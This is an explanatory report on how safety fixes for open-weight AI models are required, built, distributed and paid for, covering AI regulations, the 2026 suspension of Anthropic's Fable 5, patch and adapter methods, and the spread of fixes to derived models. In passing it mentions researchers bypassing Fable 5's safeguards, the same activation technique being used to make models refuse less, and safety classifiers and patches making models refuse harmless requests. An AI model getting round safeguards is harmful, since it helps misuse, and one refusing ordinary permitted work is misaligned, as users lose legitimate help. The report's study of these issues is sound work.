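In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The inquiries show that the agency is willing to use its ordinary powers to examine AI safety practices. They have not yet led to a public finding that either company deceived anyone, and they do not establish that an open-weight developer must keep a promise to release patches.

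| Duty | Who has it | How long | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: document the model and its test results | Providers of general-purpose models, except open ones without systemic risk | No period in Article 53 | European Commission |
| Code of Practice: keep old documentation | Signatories to the transparency chapter | 10 years after the model enters the market | European Commission, through the AI Act |
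| CRA: fix vulnerabilities | Manufacturers of products, from December 2027 | Usually at least 5 years, with updates available for at least 10 | National authorities |
| CRA: maintain a security policy | Open-source stewards, from December 2027 | While they support the software | National authorities, without fines |
| SB 53: publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | While covered, with full versions of redacted documents kept for 5 years | California's attorney general |
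| RAISE Act: publish a framework and report incidents | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | While covered | New York's attorney general |
| FTC Act: do not deceive consumers | Most companies doing business in the US | No fixed period | FTC |

### When a government forbids performance

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a US export control order to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

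Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

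The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began to return the next day, after almost three weeks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic promised in its announcement to give government testers earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

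If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people who downloaded them in the first three days could have kept using the model, but they would not have received the new classifier automatically. Customers of the hosted model lost access completely, then got the fix without installing anything.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's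 New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

| | US order on Fable 5 | China's draft rules |
|---|---|---|
| Files already downloaded | None, because the weights were closed | Exempt if the technology is already public |
| Future patches | Anthropic could develop a fix during the suspension | New weights might need a licence if they contain restricted technology |
| Hosted access | Stopped for everyone | Not covered |

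Under the Chinese draft, a European hospital could therefore keep its copy of GLM-5.3 and also use Z.ai's hosted version. But if Z.ai fixed a fault by retraining the model, the hospital might have to wait for Beijing to approve the new weights. The exemption for public technology might not apply, because the fixed version would not yet be public.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. As with the models that Microsoft withdrew, this would be much more effective against official downloads than against copies people already have.

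A support contract may not compensate users for such an interruption. US contract law usually excuses a company from doing something that a new government order has made illegal, unless the company accepted that risk. A hospital can ask for a refund of its fees for the period of the interruption and for the right to hire someone else to repair the model. It can also ask the developer to deliver each fix as soon as it is ready, since a later order would be harder to apply to a fix the hospital already has.

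## How a safety fix reaches copies and derived models

A law or contract can make a developer publish a fix, but a downloaded model stays faulty until whoever runs it installs the fix. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that when many applications share a few base models, one unrepaired flaw can cause failures in all those applications. Z.ai wrote the framework with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

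### From report to repair

Suppose a hospital pharmacist finds that an open-weight model sometimes treats a child's weight in pounds as if it were in kilograms. A child of 44 pounds weighs 20 kilograms. If the drug's dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, the child should get 300 milligrams, but the model recommends 660. The repair would go through six steps:

1. The pharmacist reports the fault, with the exact question and answer, the settings and the hash of the model file. Without the hash, the developer might test another version and find nothing wrong.
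2. The developer writes 400 similar questions, finds that the model makes the mistake in 90 of them, and uses half of the questions to make a fix.
3. The developer tests the fix on the other 200 questions. It also repeats its usual safety tests and checks questions in kilograms, which the fix might have spoiled.
4. It publishes the fix with a licence, a hash, a description of the fault and the tests.
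5. It notifies the people running the model, as far as it can find them.
6. Those people install the fix, test it on their own systems and put the new version into service.

A model could answer all 200 questions correctly and still have the fault. If it made the mistake 1.5% of the time, it would pass all 200 about once in twenty attempts, since 0.985²⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. To rule out an error rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the developer would need a perfect score on about 3,000 questions.

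Before the fix is ready, the developer can warn people to enter weights in kilograms, which avoids this fault. Nobody can misuse that advice. If attackers could exploit the fault, the developer might give hosting companies a few days to install a filter before warning the public.

### Filters, add-on parameters and new weights

The quickest fix doesn't change the weights. The developer could publish a small program that converts pounds to kilograms before a question reaches the model, or a standing instruction telling the model to convert them. The program would also work with most derived models, because it changes only the question. But it would miss a weight of "3 stone 2" if it looked only for "lb" or "pounds", and the instruction would work only if the model followed it.

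Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) found in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that telling a model to "Generate safe responses" reduced toxic text only marginally. They had more success with a patch, a small set of trained numbers that the software places in front of every request. They trained the patch to make a faulty model imitate a safer one, which required only the safer model's answers. An outside maintainer could therefore make a similar patch without the developer's training data if a safer model exists.

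On Llama 2 7B, the patch had about 200,000 parameters, cut toxicity by 69% and slowed the model by 2.5%. A LoRA adapter trained for comparison, a more common type of add-on that adjusts the model's internal layers, had 40 million parameters, cut toxicity by 73% and slowed the model by 24%. Adapters are still small compared with a whole model. *Heirloom* (2026) describes a 35-megabyte adapter for a 1.7-billion-parameter model that would itself take up about 3.4 gigabytes at the same precision.

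Separate patches may not work together. Arif and colleagues made one patch against toxic text and another against gender bias. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the original model had a toxic rate of 100%, and the first patch reduced it to 43%. Averaging the two patches returned the rate to 100%, and training the second patch on top of the first gave 83%. The best compromise was a single patch trained on one problem and then the other, with some of the earlier examples mixed in, which gave 58%.

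The bias patch alone cut the toxic rate to zero but also made the writing worse, which a developer that checked only the safety score would have missed. A developer that publishes a patch for each fault should test the patches together or offer one cumulative patch.

The developer can also retrain the model and publish replacement weights. This can correct faults that a filter or small patch cannot, but everyone has to download the whole model again, and people with derived models have to rebuild them.

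| Kind of fix | What a user installs | Use with a derived model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or standing instruction | A program or some text | Often works unchanged | Misses unexpected wording, and users can switch it off |
| Add-on parameters | A small file | Possible if the layers match | May conflict with fine-tuning or other patches |
| Replacement weights | The whole model | The maker has to rebuild the model | Cost of repeating the fine-tuning and tests |

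### Adding the fix to a derived model

A developer releases a base model with weights W, then issues a safety fix that changes them by d, so the repaired base is W + d. A hospital has fine-tuned the original base, changing its weights by t, so its derived model is W + t. The obvious way to repair the hospital's model is to add d, which gives W + t + d.

This addition is possible only if both models have the same structure, which fine-tuning usually preserves. *ZipLLM* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with three fine-tuned versions and found only small differences, centred on zero, between weights at the same positions. A new generation of a model may have a different structure. *Heirloom* describes an upgrade in which the new base had fewer layers, most of them of a different type, and a differently numbered vocabulary, so an adapter made for the old base could not be attached.

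Even if the structures match, W + t + d is only a candidate fix, because a model's behaviour is not linear in its weights. Let f measure some behaviour, such as the dose a model recommends divided by the correct dose. Then

f(W + t + d) = f(W + t) + [f(W + d) − f(W)] + I.

The first term on the right is the derived model's current behaviour, and the bracket is the fix's effect on the base model. I is the interaction between the fix and the fine-tuning. If behaviour were linear, I would be zero and the fix would have the same effect on both models.

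A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can go wrong. The model recommends the correct dose multiplied by a × b, so the product should be 1. In the base model, a is 2 and b is 1, so it recommends double the correct dose. The developer fixes this by lowering b by 0.5, which makes the product 1. The hospital's fine-tuning has changed a to 1 and b to 2, so its model also doubles the dose. Lowering b by 0.5 there reduces the product only to 1.5, so the hospital's patients would still get 50% too much. The interaction I is 0.5. Real models also multiply numbers through many layers, so the same change can have different effects in two models with the same fault.

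When two sets of changes to a model are both small, the interaction between them is often small too, which may explain why simply adding them can work well. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) took the changes that fine-tuning had made to one version of a model and added them to another version, without further training. The result often performed about as well as a version fine-tuned in the usual way. But the main comparison used tests of mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, so a model could do well on all of them and still confuse pounds with kilograms. *ReLoRA* (2026), which studies how to adapt old add-ons to updated models, cautions that reusing an add-on directly may miss the interaction between its changes and those in the update.

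Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that downstream changes can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally and without standard tests detecting it. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested whether one patch could repair many derived models that had changed in different ways. They compared an original model's internal responses to different kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless ones, and turned the difference into a small add-on. They then attached it, without retraining, to public models derived from the same base.

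The tests used 12,538 prompts from 15 benchmarks, covering harmful requests, cyberattacks, unnecessary refusals and general ability. Eight models from the Llama 3.2 1B family averaged 4.2 points below the original across the four areas, and the patch recovered 2.3 points, or about 55%. On harmful requests alone, they had lost 4.9 points and the patch added 8.5, so they became stricter than the original. For four models based on Qwen3 1.7B, the patch recovered about 36% of the overall loss, and the trade-off between safety and usefulness was sharper.

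The models behind these averages differ widely. Before patching, one Llama model scored 14.2 points worse than the original on harmful requests, while another scored 6.2 points better. The eight models also include a base model that never received the original's instruction training. Excluding that model, the average loss on harmful requests is 3.1 points. The maker of a derived model cannot tell from the average whether a patch will help, do nothing or make the model refuse reasonable questions.

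Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch withstands determined attackers, and they warn that publishing such patches carries its own risk. People have used the same kind of internal difference to make models refuse less.

The hospital could avoid adding d by repeating its fine-tuning on the repaired base. This is usually safer, but it costs more and needs the original training examples, which the hospital might not have if it downloaded someone else's derived model. *EnchTable* (2025) offers a cheaper method, which merges a general safety change into a derived model and adjusts the change during the merge to reduce conflicts. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) presents a way to move fine-tuning to a newer base without retraining, but still calls for people to monitor and validate the result.

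Compression can also erase part of a fix. Suppose a compressed copy stores each weight to one decimal place, so a weight of 0.52 becomes 0.5. If the developer's fix raises that weight to 0.54, the change is lost because 0.54 also rounds to 0.5. The maker of a compressed copy therefore has to test it after compression, even if the full-size version has passed.

### Finding the people who run the model

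*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derived models over five generations, but only 18 came directly from IBM's model. If IBM notified the makers of those 18 of a fix, users of the other 128 would depend on somebody passing the notice on.

Information that would help with a repair is also often lost when one model is derived from another. On average, a derived model's card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". A user checking whether the pounds fault affects their model may be unable to find out which version of the base model it came from.

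In 15% of 320,065 pairs of a model and one derived from it, the derived model stated a different licence from the original. Most of these changes were from restrictive to permissive terms, and Gemma's terms most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. The maker of a derived model cannot grant rights they don't have, so someone who repairs a derived model labelled Apache 2.0 and publishes the result could break the original model's terms.

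A recent change to a model's page may not be a repair to the model. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream* (2025) sorted changes to models' repositories into types that include new licence notices, links and file formats. To tell whether a fault has been fixed, a user would need a list of known faults and the versions that fix them, which software projects often provide.

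Public warnings do not necessarily stop people from using a model either. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, mostly for dangers in their files or in the code that runs them. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in public code on GitHub, across more than 5,000 projects. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned derivatives and appeared in more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face.

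One flagged text classifier, with over 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 projects and had 24 derivatives. A mention in old code does not prove that anyone still runs the model, and some developers may have seen the warning and judged the risk low. But security scanners can detect many of these flaws automatically, while no scanner would flag a model that confuses pounds with kilograms, so fewer people would probably hear about that fault.

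The rates in this table are invented, to show how losses at each step add up.

| Step | Direct users of the base | Users of derived models |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the notice | 60% | 40% |
| Can apply the fix, among those notified | 90% | 50% |
| Re-test and install it, among those who can apply it | 70% | 60% |
| End up with a repaired model | 37.8% | 12% |

Out of 1,000 users of derived models, 400 would receive the notice, 200 of them could apply the fix, and 120 would finish applying it, leaving 880 with a faulty model. Raising the share who receive the notice by ten percentage points would raise the number of repaired models to 150. The same increase in the share who can apply the fix would give 144, and in the share who finish, 140, so it makes sense to start with the step with the lowest success rate.

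A notice is less likely to reach users when it has to pass through more generations of derived models. If the makers at each generation have a 40% chance of passing it on, only 6.4% of third-generation users will receive it.

### Maintaining a model without its developer

If the developer has closed, the hospital can still maintain its model, but only if it prepared in time. It needs pinned files, so that its software loads an exact version, identified by a hash, rather than the newest one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that an adapter can change a model's behaviour while the base weights stay the same, and that altering the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model, can affect how the model handles dangerous requests. The hospital should therefore also pin its adapters, tokenizer, filters and standing instructions.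 Nguyen and colleagues found no sign of such checks in the common ways that projects loaded flagged models.

The hospital should also keep its fine-tuning examples and settings so that it can repeat the fine-tuning on a repaired base model. A mirror can replace a lost file, but not training examples that the hospital has discarded.

Next, it needs tests it can rerun, including the questions, the grading code and the results from before the change. It should add questions for each new fault, because a later fix might bring that fault back.

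Anyone repairing a model needs the right to change it and share the repaired version, under the licences of that model and every model it derives from. Without the right to share repairs, ten hospitals whose models have the same fault may have to pay for ten separate fixes. A clause requiring users to update does not help once nobody is making updates.

Finally, someone has to receive fault reports and publish repairs. A developer can give a security contact on release day and name a successor to take over if it stops work. The successor needs access to the model's page and the key for signing files. Otherwise, several groups may publish rival fixes, and users will not know which to trust. The successor should also have dedicated funding and agree to the role in writing, because being named on a model card does not oblige anyone to respond to reports. An escrow agreement could also give the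 successor the developer's unpublished test records.

### Proposals for safety cards and shared duties

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard safety card with a contact for safety concerns, a process for reporting faults and a date for the next review. The card also includes instructions for people who fine-tune a model to test it again and to replace or update the card.

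A study of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 found that almost all had a model card and 75.2% included some safety information. The 75.2% figure is probably too high because the search keywords included "capabilities" and "environment". More popular models did not have more thorough safety documentation.

One objection is that people often ignore compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards have more technically skilled readers. Many people who fine-tune models do have those skills, but a clinic that installs a finished product is less likely to. Developers may also describe their own models too favourably, and the proposal relies on outside audits and checks by hosting sites to correct this.

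The template's length is a bigger problem. A volunteer who fine-tunes a model over a weekend is unlikely to fill in details of training methods, data sources and many kinds of test. A shorter card would be more realistic, and could list the exact base version, the changes made, the tests repeated, a contact and the date when support ends. Users can check the contact by sending a message.

Chae and colleagues also suggest that hosting sites automatically pass information about a model's origins to the models derived from it. Hugging Face already records the base model when makers declare it, as many do, so it could send a fault notice to the owner of every declared descendant. For Granite 3.1, the notices would cover all 146 derived models, not just the first 18. They would not reach the owners of undeclared models or anyone who runs a downloaded copy without an account.

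Tse and colleagues divide responsibility among developers, hosts, people who adapt models and companies that build products with them. They advise developers to re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change to its data, training or tools. But their post-release measures mostly concern tracing models and controlling access on hosting sites, and none requires the developer to supply fixes for a set period. Z.ai could commit to such a period for its own releases without waiting for the rest of the industry.

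### Who would pay

In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 24% named "ongoing maintenance and updates" as a challenge of using open models. The figure ranged from 18% in Greater China to 31% in South America. Computing costs were the most common challenge, at 27%, and 22% named a lack of specialised support. These answers suggest a market for paid maintenance, but they do not show how much anyone would pay or how many respondents were thinking of safety fixes.

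Suppose a fix costs $120,000 to make and is worth $10,000 to each of 60 companies. No company would pay for the fix alone, even though together they would gain $600,000. They could split the cost at $2,000 each, but each would rather let the others pay and download the result.

A hosting company could solve part of this problem. If 40 of the 60 companies use the same host, the host could charge each of them $3,000, pay for the fix and install it for those running the standard model. Companies that sell products in the EU may also contribute because of their duties under the Cyber Resilience Act.

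Testing a fix can cost more than making it. If each of the 60 companies spends $5,000 checking the repaired model, the total is $300,000, compared with $120,000 to make the fix. If the developer publishes tests that reduce the cost to $1,000 per company, the companies together save $240,000.
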